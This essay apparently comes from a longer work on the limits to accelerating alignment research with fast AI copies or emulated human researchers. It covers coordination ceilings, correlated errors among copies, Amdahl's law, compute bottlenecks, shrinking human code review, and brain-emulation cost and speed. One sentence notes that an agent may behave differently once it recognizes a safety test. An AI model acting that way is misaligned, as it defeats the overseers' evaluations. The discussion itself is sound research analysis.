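However strong the discount, N^λ has no upper limit. At λ = 0.4, a trillion researchers would progress about 63,000 times as fast as one, finishing a century's work in under a day. Trammell thinks this is implausible and that economists' standard models of automated research have the same flaw. His example is a factory in which robots build robots. No number of today's engineers using today's tools could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

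He argues that the parallelization technology of the day, meaning the tools for dividing work and recombining the results, limits how many researchers can contribute usefully at once. In the formula, a ceiling P replaces N whenever N is larger than P. If a laboratory has 200,000 AI researchers but can coordinate only 5,000, then at λ = 0.55 they progress about 110 times as fast as one researcher, compared with more than 800 times as fast without the ceiling. Better coordination tools would raise P. Running the 5,000 faster would help immediately, as long as they were not waiting for experiments.

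Trammell asks whether AI that improves AI would set off an explosion of progress. The answer depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as effective research input, it never limits progress, and the standard models are right. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

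Part of the ceiling comes from experiments, because a training run contains long sequences of computations in which later steps must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs side by side, but only something like a faster chip shortens each run. A laboratory also couldn't avoid the sequence by trying every possible model at once, because a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Trammell calculates that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a store large enough to hold them all.

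The rest of the limit comes from coordination, where AI researchers have an advantage. A new copy can start with everything an existing copy knows, and can read that copy's code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together when machines take over from humans. The jump would help alignment more if it came when AI researchers first became available, because a laboratory could then put most of them to work before advanced AI arrives. If it takes years of trial and error, running many copies would add little in that time.

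Nobody has measured where the ceiling is. Trammell thinks that in the past it rose fast enough that a shortage of researchers was more often the problem, so there are few historical cases in which the ceiling was the main constraint. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. At some size, additional agents would mostly repeat one another's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far that point moves. For alignment, the hard part would be finding a problem on which progress is as easy to score.

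### Copies share their blind spots

Ten copies of one AI model have roughly the same education and habits, whereas ten human researchers differ in both. Trammell imagines that every copy of a current model is as able as Einstein. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed about what the theory meant.

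Statistics gives a rough idea of how much this can cost. Suppose a laboratory asks N copies to estimate the chance that a safety method will fail, and averages their answers. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the average is only as accurate as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With ρ = 0.1, a hundred copies are worth about nine independent judges, and a thousand copies are worth about ten. With ρ = 0.5, no number of copies is worth more than two. The correlations among real AI researchers on questions like this could be higher or lower. But even a modest correlation makes most of a very large group redundant for this purpose, and the laboratory might mistake a thousand agreeing answers for strong evidence.

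A manager can prevent duplication by giving each copy a separate task, but the copies would still misjudge the same things, including when they review one another's work. Extra speed does not remove a shared mistake either, though it lets a researcher go through more evidence that might reveal it. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that someone has solved this problem before AutomatedCorp exists. When a reader asked how such a company would notice something all its researchers had overlooked, the reply was that human companies have the same difficulty, and that AI researchers might be more willing to experiment with their own methods.

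Trammell agrees that low diversity is a severe limitation today, but expects it to be temporary. Developers can change a neural network much more easily than a human brain, so they could eventually make teams of copies more varied than any human group by training them further on different material or letting them learn from different experience. Random differences are easy to create, but it is much harder to make copies differ as Bohr and Einstein did, each with a worked-out position that the other had to answer. A laboratory would also have to create these differences without making any of the copies worse at research.

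### What neither speed nor numbers can replace

The formula treats all researchers as equally able. If a better researcher does the same work in less time, a multiplier for quality, q, can correct this:

rate of progress ≈ q × s × N^λ

No value of q is right when a problem has a step that the average colleague would never find. Adding more colleagues of the same ability, or making them think faster, would not solve such a problem.

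It is less clear how often research is like this. Researchers can divide a large step into smaller ones and write down what they learn, which high jumpers cannot do. If each researcher has even a small chance of finding the step, a large enough group working independently will probably find it. The group also has to recognize it, which is rarely a problem with a mathematical proof. But when the missing step is a better way of thinking about a problem, a team of average researchers could produce it and then discard it, because judging such ideas takes much the same ability as having them. Alignment has problems of both kinds, and an exceptional researcher is hardest to replace on those where nobody else can check the result.

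Forecasters generally think researchers' ability matters a lot. Davidson and Houlden expect that replacing an AI company's average researchers with AI systems as good as its best researcher would be worth much more than having 30 times as many average researchers. In the exchange about λ, the critic did not believe that one average researcher at 16 times normal speed could match a thousand colleagues, but found it very slightly plausible that OpenAI's best researcher could compete with the company at that speed.

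Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* attempts to put speed, number and quality on one scale, effective compute, which counts a better algorithm as extra computing power. Its guess is that once AI can do all of an AI company's research, each tenfold rise in effective compute could give three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and 20 times better in rank, like moving from the 1,000th best person in a profession to the 50th best. Developers could choose a different mix.

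The essay's worked example starts with 20,000 AI researchers at s = 50, each about as good as the tenth-best human in the field. Its median forecast is six tenfold rises in the first year after full automation. By the end of that year, there would be about 20 million researchers at s = 200, all far better than any human. To rank researchers better than anyone alive, the essay uses a thought experiment in which the best researcher is chosen from many Earths.

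Faster thinking accounts for only part of the starting speed of 50. The essay multiplies a factor of 5 for thinking speed, 3 for working around the clock, 2 for better coordination, and 2 for adjusting how much computing each task gets or handing some of it to a cheaper, faster model. The product is 60, which the essay rounds down to 50. In subjective time, the speedup would be about 15, so a 25-year chain of thought would take about 20 months, compared with six months at s = 50.

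In this forecast, extra copies contribute more than extra speed. Over the six rises, each researcher becomes about four times as fast, while the number of copies grows a thousandfold, which is worth a factor of 16 even at λ = 0.4 if the laboratory can coordinate them all. An emulation laboratory with costs proportional to speed would choose speed over copies. The calculation may differ for AI models because, as Greenblatt and Lifland mention, running a model more slowly uses computing power more efficiently. Faster work would therefore need more computing power per task, so a laboratory should save speed for sequential work that more copies cannot shorten.

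The gain in quality may be worth more than either, but it is the least certain part of the estimate. Redwood Research prefers to measure it in standard deviations of human ability, and estimates a gain of about 1.2 for each tenfold rise. The evidence includes the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams such as the LSAT, and gaps of about one standard deviation between successive OpenAI reasoning models in programming contests. Both kinds of test have known answers, and the contest problems take hours at most. The essay says that returns could diminish sharply just beyond the human range, even though the best human researchers are now much more productive than typical ones.

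## What keeps faster thinking from producing faster results?

Most research projects involve some waiting for training runs to finish, for colleagues to check the work or for managers to act on it. Thinking faster does not shorten these waits, so they limit how much it can speed up a project. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 about how much extra processors could speed up a program.

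Suppose a project takes one year, of which a fraction f is thinking and the rest is waiting. For a researcher with speed factor s, the thinking takes f/s of a year and the waiting still takes 1 − f. The project as a whole therefore speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If thinking takes up 70% of a one-year project (f = 0.7) and becomes 50 times as fast (s = 50), the project takes 0.3 + 0.014 = 0.314 years, so it goes about 3.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would only make it 3.3 times as fast. If f is 0.9, the project goes about 8.5 times as fast at s = 50, and the maximum is 10 times.

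At s = 50, 85% of the second project's remaining time is waiting. Doubling the researcher's speed would raise the overall speed-up only from 8.5 to 9.2, while halving the waits would raise it to 14.7.

Under this law, waiting severely limits how much faster thinking can shorten Soares's 25-year chunks of serial work. If five of the 25 years are waiting, thinking 50 times faster cuts the other 20 years to about five months, but the chunk still takes 5.4 years. If advanced AI is three years away, no speed of thought would finish the chunk in time, because the waiting alone takes five years.

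### Training runs and computing power

Experiments on AI models take time to run, and laboratories have a limited number of chips to run them on. The five researchers whom Forethought interviewed in March 2024 mostly expected this to be the main constraint on a company staffed by AI copies that think 30 times as fast as people. One of them said that experiments were already queuing for computing power, so many new ideas would mostly lengthen the queue. The interviews were about capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, and not about safety research.

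Each researcher also considered a project of their own that had taken at least a month. One thought the new staff would have made it 50% faster, and another thought ten times as fast. If the only change were thinking 30 times as fast, these estimates would imply, by Amdahl's law, that waiting took up about two thirds of the first project's time and 7% of the second's. The two may have had different kinds of project in mind.

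The researchers also disagreed about how much more a tireless AI staff could learn from the same chips. Such a staff could watch every run and stop it once the result was clear. It could also remove subtle bugs, and one interviewee counted realizing only after an experiment that its question was misguided as a bug. Estimates of how much faster experiments would go ranged from 5% to five times if there were no bugs, and from 5% to ten times if experiments were run at a smaller scale wherever possible. Those who expected little from better design thought that competent people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much anyone can improve on those choices. One of the others suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value and that AI researchers would pick more of them.

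The gains should be largest for small experiments, where writing the code takes most of the time. Large runs have fewer bugs to remove, because developers usually test them at a small scale first. Some work needs few chips. One interviewee mentioned prompting and fine-tuning (a short period of further training on a finished model), and said that a lack of talent limits fine-tuning more than a lack of computing power does. Alignment researchers use both methods heavily.

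Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for the shortage, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually caps progress. They used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to see how far these companies shifted towards chips as chips became cheaper relative to salaries.

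Whitfill and Wu got two opposite answers. If research depends on total computing power, the elasticity is about 2.6, so thought replaces chips easily. If it depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, the elasticity is about zero, so extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. The second answer rests on weak data, because they had no direct figures for research computing power. They assumed it was a third of training computing power at every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong.

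Later models have not settled the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes computing power for experiments among several possible bottlenecks, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves it for future research.

### Models that do not exist yet

Some experiments cannot begin because nobody has built the model they need. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. A very fast thinker who had only GPT-2 might have invented the method, tested it and wrongly concluded it was useless.

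Alignment researchers face the same difficulty with methods for supervising an AI that is more capable than its supervisors. They can use stand-ins, such as a weak model supervising a stronger one, but they won't know how well the results carry over until the more capable AI exists. If it arrives six months before the deadline, a researcher at s = 50 has 25 subjective years to study it, but only six calendar months to run experiments on it. She can write the code and plan for different results in advance, but better experimental design would not make the AI arrive any sooner.

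### Biology and institutions

Biomedical research has some waits that nobody can remove. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications on AI and laboratory automation, and concluded that present systems could roughly double the speed of research. For advanced future systems, it set ceilings of 100 times for cognitive tasks, such as analysing data, and 25 times for physical laboratory work.

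Their example is a three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of experiments. Three of those 12 months go to processes that can't be sped up, such as cell growth. At the maximum speed-ups, the cognitive work shrinks to about a week and the rest of the laboratory work to about 11 days. The project then takes 3.6 months, a tenfold speed-up, and more than 80% of that time is spent waiting for the biological processes. If only the cognitive work speeds up, the project still takes about a year.

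These ceilings are generous because they draw on the most favourable reports about single tasks. In one, an AI system wrote an encyclopedia-style article in eight minutes, while human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours. Hebenstreit and colleagues showed their figures to eight senior biomedical researchers. All seven who gave an opinion on experiment design thought the ceiling was too high, and seven of the eight thought the same about carrying out experiments and about generating hypotheses.

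The example also counts ethics approval and publication as cognitive tasks that could go 100 times as fast. Hebenstreit and colleagues themselves cite average times of 50 to 138 days for ethics approval and 17 weeks for peer review, although a reviewer spends only about six hours on each round. The manuscript spends almost all of those 17 weeks waiting for someone to pick it up, so a reviewer who worked fifty times as fast would need only about seven minutes per round but would barely shorten the total. If one 50-day approval and one 17-week review took as long as they do now, the project would take about nine months, a fourfold speed-up instead of a tenfold one.

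Alignment researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, and they can publish online without waiting for a journal. Institutions delay them more after they have a result, when someone has to act on it. Only the company that owns a model can decide to retrain it or delay its release, and new legal requirements usually take longer than a company's decision. A safety method that is ready a month before it is needed is of little use if the company takes six months to adopt it.

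### The novelty bottleneck

Human judgement can also hold up a project that needs no formal approval. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models a person who directs AI agents through a task made up of E decisions. For routine decisions, the agents can guess what she wants. For a novel share of them, ν, they can't, so she has to tell them. She also spends time checking their output, correcting mistakes and dividing the task into pieces. Her total effort is

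H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the c terms are the effort per decision that goes into checking, correcting and dividing. Better agents make these terms smaller, but a task twice as large still takes her twice as much effort. Agents that make the right decision 99% of the time would complete a chain of 100 decisions without a mistake only 37% of the time, so she has to keep checking.

The novel share limits the speed-up in the same way as waiting time does in Amdahl's law. If a tenth of a project is novel decisions that a person must make one after another, even infinitely fast agents can make the project at most ten times as fast. Liang uses this to interpret a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. A tenfold speed-up would compress the century into ten years, the slower end of that range.

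Liang acknowledges that the model largely assumes its main result. Effort grows in proportion to the task because the model assumes that each decision takes a fixed amount of effort and that a constant share of decisions is novel. If agents learned during a task, the novel share could fall, and effort might grow much more slowly than the task did. Automatic checks also reduce effort, because a computer can verify a formal proof or run tests on a program, which leaves the person less to inspect. In Liang's model, the hardest work is both novel and impossible to check automatically, and much conceptual alignment research fits that description.

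The person could also save effort by trusting the agents and checking their work less. In most fields, she could use their track record to decide how much to trust them, but whether AI agents deserve such trust is part of what alignment research is supposed to establish.

The bottleneck applies when people thinking at normal speed (s = 1) direct fast machines. It is less of a problem if whoever makes the novel decisions also thinks faster. Liang gives the example of an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a human and gets through a year of successive insights in a few days. A larger number of slower copies could not do this.

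### More code, fewer finished products

Researchers have already looked for such bottlenecks in software development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Adopting every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of saved batches of code changes by 180%. It raised the number of projects the developers worked on by only 50%, and the number of software releases by only 30%.

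The last comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because it counts coding by agents that work alone, which could not publish releases and so added nothing to their 30% rise. Without these agents, coding activity rose by 140%. By Amdahl's law, an increase of that size would raise releases by roughly 30% if writing code were 40% of the work behind a release and the other 60% went no faster.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so more code adds little without more human work. They describe the model behind this estimate as highly stylized. Releases also lag behind code, so later data might show a smaller gap between the two. But more of the gain was lost after release. App stores received more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, either because the additional apps were poor or because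 users had not found them.

In a second study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examined where extra code piles up inside a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's technology chief asked its engineers to double their completed pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that other people normally check before it goes in. The researchers found that by April 2026 the average developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company's total had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

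The company kept up mainly by giving less of the reviewing to humans:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The remaining human review was still slow. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than others of similar size by the same author. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is mildly reassuring, but He and colleagues note that this measure misses many kinds of defect. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with no limits on spending for AI tools, so a typical firm might see a smaller increase in output.

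AI research shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organizations and reports that the typical human review rate is about eight percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for others. Some companies want to remove human review entirely. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), the software company StrongDM tells its agents that humans must not review code.

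That trade may be sensible for a product whose faults show up quickly and are easy to fix, but it is worse for alignment research. The main product of alignment research is often evidence that a system is safe, and a result is weaker evidence if no trusted person has checked it.

### Which alignment work waits most?

No study has measured how alignment researchers divide their time between thinking and waiting. A rough judgement for three kinds of work might look like this:

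| Source of delay | Theory | Interpretability | Empirical safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running experiments | Small | Moderate, since most use a finished model | Large, especially if models need training |
| Limited computing power | Small | Moderate, and greater for larger models | Large |
| Models that do not exist yet | Small until someone tests the theory | Moderate | Large |
| Human review | Large, unless a computer can check the proof | Moderate | Moderate |
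| Institutional decisions | Small until someone applies the result | Moderate, for access to companies' models | Large, for access and release decisions |

As an invented example, suppose that waiting takes up 2% of the time in a theory project, 20% in an interpretability project and 50% in a safety test. If thinking becomes 50 times as fast (s = 50), the theory project goes about 25 times as fast, the interpretability project about 4.6 times and the safety test about twice.

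Soares expects theory to require the longest chains of serial work, so the work that most needs fast thinkers may also be the least delayed by waiting. The 2% would be too low if a colleague at s = 1 had to approve every step. A team whose members all thought at s = 50 could review its own arguments at that speed, and would face the delay only when it had to convince outsiders.

### How to shrink the waits

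Amdahl's law treats the waiting time as fixed, but researchers chose their current methods while thinking at normal speed. Much faster researchers would have a strong reason to plan their projects differently.

Running experiments in parallel can shorten the wait. Suppose the five years of waiting in the 25-year chunk consist of five one-year experiments. If none of them depends on another's result, a laboratory with enough chips can run all five in the first year. At s = 50, the whole chunk then takes at most 1.4 years instead of 5.4.

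Even when each experiment depends on the result of the last, the laboratory can save time by using more computing power. Suppose a series has five experiments, and each has two plausible results that lead to different next experiments. The laboratory could run every possible sequence at once, which takes 31 experiments instead of five. This works only if someone can predict the possible results, but a researcher at s = 50 has plenty of time to think them through. The approach doesn't help a laboratory that is already short of chips.

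A fast researcher can also work on something else while she waits. Less of her speed then goes to waste, though the first project doesn't finish any sooner. Liang mentions a related reply to Amdahl, Gustafson's law, according to which people with more processing power often take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones faster. For alignment, that helps only if the larger problem is worth solving before the deadline.

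Smaller experiments shorten the wait for results. Whitfill and Wu point out that if researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland guess that a company with fully automated research might train a model roughly as capable as GPT-4 in a week on 100 H100 chips. But experiments can shrink only so far, because some methods work only on large models and some dangerous behaviour may appear only in them.

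Simulation could speed up biology more than AI research. Hebenstreit and colleagues leave it out of their estimates, but an accurate computer model of a cell could eliminate some of the three months of growing real cells in their example. An AI experiment already runs on a computer, and an exact simulation of a training run would take about as much computing as the run itself. Safety testers can still simulate the setting where an AI will work. They might give an agent thousands of invented office tasks in a day instead of watching it for months in a real office, though an agent that recognizes the test may behave differently.

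Delays caused by people call for changes in how organizations work. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer recommends smaller teams, with more people assigned to the later stages of a project. An alignment laboratory that expected much faster researchers could similarly train more reviewers in advance. It could also make some decisions early. If a company has already agreed which test results would make it delay a release, it can act on those results within days instead of starting the debate when they arrive.

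## Could human researchers be made to think faster?

If everyone in a laboratory thought fifty times as fast, human review would cause little delay. But someone would first have to create such researchers, either by emulating human researchers or by enhancing the brains of living ones.

In 2023, the researcher David Dalrymple, who goes by davidad, presented a plan for building the emulations in a ten-minute talk. He called it the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, he discussed it with Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's co-author on a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation. The plan would run alignment researchers faster without otherwise changing them, which their host saw as a third option besides slowing AI down and making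 the researchers more productive.

### Scan, infer, simulate

The plan has three main steps. First, technicians would preserve a brain, cut it up and scan it finely enough to show every synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another. This would destroy the brain, so a living volunteer would die. A machine-learning system would then infer from the scan how each cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Finally, a computer would simulate all the cells together.

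Davidad argues that the scan can leave out DNA and most of a cell's interior. People react within a fraction of a second, so single neurons must respond faster still. In that time, chemicals can diffuse across the tiny gap at a synapse but not much further. The remaining signalling therefore has to be electrical, and voltages in brain tissue exist only across cell membranes.

Besides the shapes and connections of the cells, it has to capture which proteins are where in their membranes. These proteins convert chemical signals into electrical ones, and davidad expects dozens of kinds to matter, some exciting a neuron and others inhibiting it, at various speeds. An ordinary image doesn't show where each kind is.

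To learn how structure determines activity, researchers would start with organoids, small clumps of human brain cells grown in a dish. They would record an organoid's activity while it was alive, then slice and scan it, and check whether a simulation built from the scan produced the same activity.

### 600,000 microscopes

The scan would be the expensive part. Expansion microscopy swells tissue with a gel until light microscopes can make out details that are normally too small for them. The human central nervous system has a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Stretching it 11-fold in each direction multiplies the volume by 11³, or 1,331, which gives about 1.9 cubic metres. A fast microscope covers about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres per second, so the scan takes

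1.9 / 10⁻¹⁴ = 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds

or about six million years for one microscope. Finishing in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes. At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion, not counting research, staff or running costs.

Synchrotrons, particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays, would be much cheaper. They now scan a cubic millimetre in about 600 seconds, and davidad assumes that further development could make this ten times faster. Scanning the expanded brain would then take roughly 3,000 years on one beamline, or ten years on 300. At $10 million each, the 300 beamlines would cost $3 billion.

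However, X-rays can barely tell one protein from another, so the cheaper plan works only if a cell's shape reveals which proteins it has. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes some evidence for this from an experiment on mouse cortex, in which the size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength. Strength is only one of the properties a simulation needs, and testing whether shape also predicts the others requires seeing the proteins in at least some samples.

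Davidad expects membrane proteins to be the main obstacle. Researchers would have to give each protein its own combination of fluorescent markers, like a barcode, and nobody knows whether the chemistry can distinguish enough of them. He put the chance that membrane proteins would block the plan at about 70%, compared with about 30% for glia, the brain cells that are not neurons.

Another participant was more worried about finding the source of errors. When a simulation doesn't match the living tissue, the fault could be in the program, the scan, the recording, or some part of the biology that nobody thought to measure. With so many adjustable numbers, a team could tune a wrong model until it fitted the data.

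Later estimates of the cost differ widely. In an essay for Asimov Press, Maximilian Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, scales up from the mouse and gets about $100 billion for the first human wiring diagram. A sceptical 2026 assessment of what emulation could contribute to the AI transition estimates that it would take $1–2 billion worth of microscope parts and only 16,000 microscope-years, compared with davidad's six million. This estimate assumes much faster optics, which nobody has yet combined with the necessary tissue preparation.

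### The problem of learning

A perfect scan would still capture the brain at a single moment. Current AI models mostly learn during training and then run with fixed connections, but a brain learns while it works. Its synapses respond within milliseconds, and recent use makes them stronger or weaker for up to a few seconds. Over minutes and hours, experience changes their strength more permanently. Over days and weeks, neurons grow new connections and lose old ones. Neuroscientists have good equations for the fast changes but much poorer ones for the slow changes that long-term memory depends on.

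The slow changes are hard to study because a detailed scan destroys the tissue, so a scientist can look at the proteins in a given synapse only once. She can instead grow many similar neurons, stimulate them in different ways and scan them at different times. According to the 2026 assessment, a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements are needed. Each batch of neurons also takes one to three months to mature.

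Davidad's argument about what to scan doesn't help here, because it starts from fast reactions, which show only what the brain uses in the first second or so. One commenter on the 2023 discussion pointed out that the worm *C. elegans* does some of its learning through proteins inside its neurons, over several hours. If humans do something similar, a scan of the membranes would miss that learning.

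Mistakes in the learning rules could also change the person. Lack of sleep, antidepressants and small genetic differences all affect how people learn or feel. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might start as a faithful copy of a careful researcher but have noticeably different judgement after a few subjective months. The original researcher's carefulness would then be a weaker reason to trust the emulation.

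Davidad has said repeatedly that any upload made by a process he knows of probably could not learn or form memories. According to the host of the discussion, he has compared such an upload to H.M., a patient who could not form new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953.

### Would a forgetful researcher be useful?

An emulated researcher with fixed neural connections could answer questions using what she knew when she was scanned. She might read a short proof and find the mistake in it. But she could not spend a month learning a new field, because she would retain nothing from the first day's work.

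One commenter on *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* thought an emulated researcher who could not learn would be nearly useless. People can imagine an upside-down purple tree and immediately answer questions about it by combining things they already know. He argued that GPT-4 could do that too, so nobody needs an emulation for it. But he said GPT-4 lacked the human ability to work something out over days or weeks, which involves lasting changes to synapses. A copy of the physicist Edward Witten that could not learn, for example, would still know far more string theory than GPT-4, but it could not write groundbreaking new papers as he does.

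In reply, the host imagined scanning an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist just before the exam, and guessed that the copy would do about as well as the original, even without learning. The commenter conceded that it might, because most of the learning had happened in the months of practice beforehand.

In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard on that year's problems, so a forgetful emulation would now compete with AI systems that can do the same work and cost far less to run. The remaining reason to prefer her would be that people trust her more.

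Davidad was undecided, but thought a mind without learning might be enough if *factored cognition* is true. This is the idea that people can break hard problems into small pieces, each solvable by someone who sees only that piece. The emulation could solve one piece, write down the answer and start afresh on the next. Speed would still help, since many pieces would depend on earlier answers. But notes can only contain what someone can put into words, and it may take months of confused thinking before anyone can do that for a new concept in alignment. A mind that forgets therefore seems poorly suited to the kind of serial work Soares describes.

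*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* also leaves the question open. It allows that a copy of the brain's electrical structure alone, without learning, might be useful and fairly easy to make. Davidad is more pessimistic. He does not think even emulations with every mechanism of learning would save the world, and he has stopped pursuing the idea. Others in the discussion disagreed about whether a hundred years of research by unenhanced people would be enough.

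### How fast would an emulation run?

Early writers on uploads imagined speedups of thousands or millions of times. The figure in the 2026 assessment is about 5 times, which is one author's rough estimate. The AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices that contain the calculations.

The estimate starts with the memory needed to store the current state of each of the brain's roughly 170 trillion synapses. This takes a few petabytes (millions of gigabytes), while an H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes. The resulting estimate is that one emulation needs between 10,000 and 40,000 such chips, with 20,000 as the central figure.

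The simulation spreads 86 billion neurons over 20,000 chips, so each chip handles 4.3 million. It advances in steps of 100 microseconds of brain time. In each step, a chip spends about 11 microseconds calculating what its neurons do next. All the chips then have to exchange signals before any can begin the next step, because a neuron on one chip may affect neurons on many others.

An emulation at speed factor s has 100/s microseconds for each step:

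| Speed factor | Time available per step | Left after calculating the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 89 microseconds |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | 9 microseconds |
| 10 | 10 microseconds | None |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | None |

At s = 5, the chips have 9 microseconds left to update synapses and send signals to each other, which the author thinks is feasible. At s = 10, they cannot even finish calculating the neurons in time.

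Using more chips would help up to a point. With 40,000 chips, each would need only about 5.5 microseconds for its neurons, so s = 10 might be possible at twice the cost. But at s = 100, sending a signal across the network and back would take up the whole microsecond, however many chips there were. So on today's kind of hardware, cost would stay proportional to speed over a far smaller range than Hanson expects, and Salamon's thousandfold emulations would need a different kind of computer.

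The calculation time depends on how much detail a faithful emulation needs, which Zanichelli and colleagues call radically uncertain. They note that the 2008 roadmap's estimates for a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second. The 11-microsecond figure comes from a model in their report with five electrical compartments per neuron, but they say a highly detailed model might need hundreds. With a hundred, each step would take about 230 microseconds, and the emulation would think at less than half of human speed. With the simplest neuron models, the calculation would take well under a microsecond, and the network between the chips would limit the speed.

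The central estimate of 20,000 chips also assumes that the simulation can leave out many of the weakest synapses without harm, which nobody has tested in a detailed brain simulation. Together the chips hold 1.6 petabytes, while the full set of synapses, including what they need for learning, would take about 3.5. Unlike the two models in the 2025 report, the estimate reserves computing power for long-term learning, but researchers still have to discover the rules for that learning.

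Actual simulations are much slower. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a network of 86 billion simple neurons on 14,012 graphics chips. The network ran 65 times slower than real time when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 times slower when they fired about 30 times a second. More firing means more signals between chips, and the chips spent much of their time waiting for one another. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) stated that no existing technology could simulate a nearly complete human brain faster than real time.

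Reaching s = 5 from there would require a simulation 300 to 600 times faster, with more complicated neurons. Newer chips would provide part of the speed-up. The assessment also relies on updating each synapse only when a signal arrives, instead of at every step. This avoids much unnecessary calculation, because most neurons fire at most a few times a second. The author expects this to make the whole simulation 10 to 50 times faster, but published tests of the method cover only networks small enough for one chip. A speed factor of 5 is therefore better treated as an optimistic target than as a forecast.

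It could also overestimate the cost, though others have given even higher estimates. A commenter on the 2023 discussion estimated that one emulation would need 300,000 times the processing power of GPT-4. That would take 1.2 million A100s (the chip before the H100), costing about $30 billion, and the emulation would talk at roughly GPT-4's speed.

At $2 per chip-hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. If the emulation runs continuously at s = 5, one of Soares's 25-year chunks of thought would take five calendar years and cost about $1.75 billion. A large AI company could afford that, but it would have to prefer the emulation to the 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model that the author thinks could run on the same chips.

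### Before or after advanced AI?

Schons's optimistic estimate is that the first human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. He says it could easily cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute, a Seattle research organization that employs a co-author of the 2025 report, said in May 2026 that human emulation was probably a few decades away.

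Published forecasts for advanced AI range from the next few years to the middle of the century. The 2026 assessment forecasts it within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. On that schedule, emulated researchers would arrive too late to do the work they were meant for. If advanced AI takes until 2050, Schons's optimistic date would leave them a few years. At s = 5, three calendar years would give each of them 15 subjective years, enough for substantial research but not for a 25-year chunk.

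AI could speed up the development of emulations, but not enough for them to arrive before advanced AI. Schons points out that the work has dozens of interdependent steps, and that chemistry and physics determine how long many of them take. According to the 2026 assessment, if advanced AI appeared tomorrow, researchers would still have to wait for neurons to mature, test the method on at least one mouse brain and then process a human one. The author thinks this would take about six months if everything worked the first time, and quite possibly more than a year.

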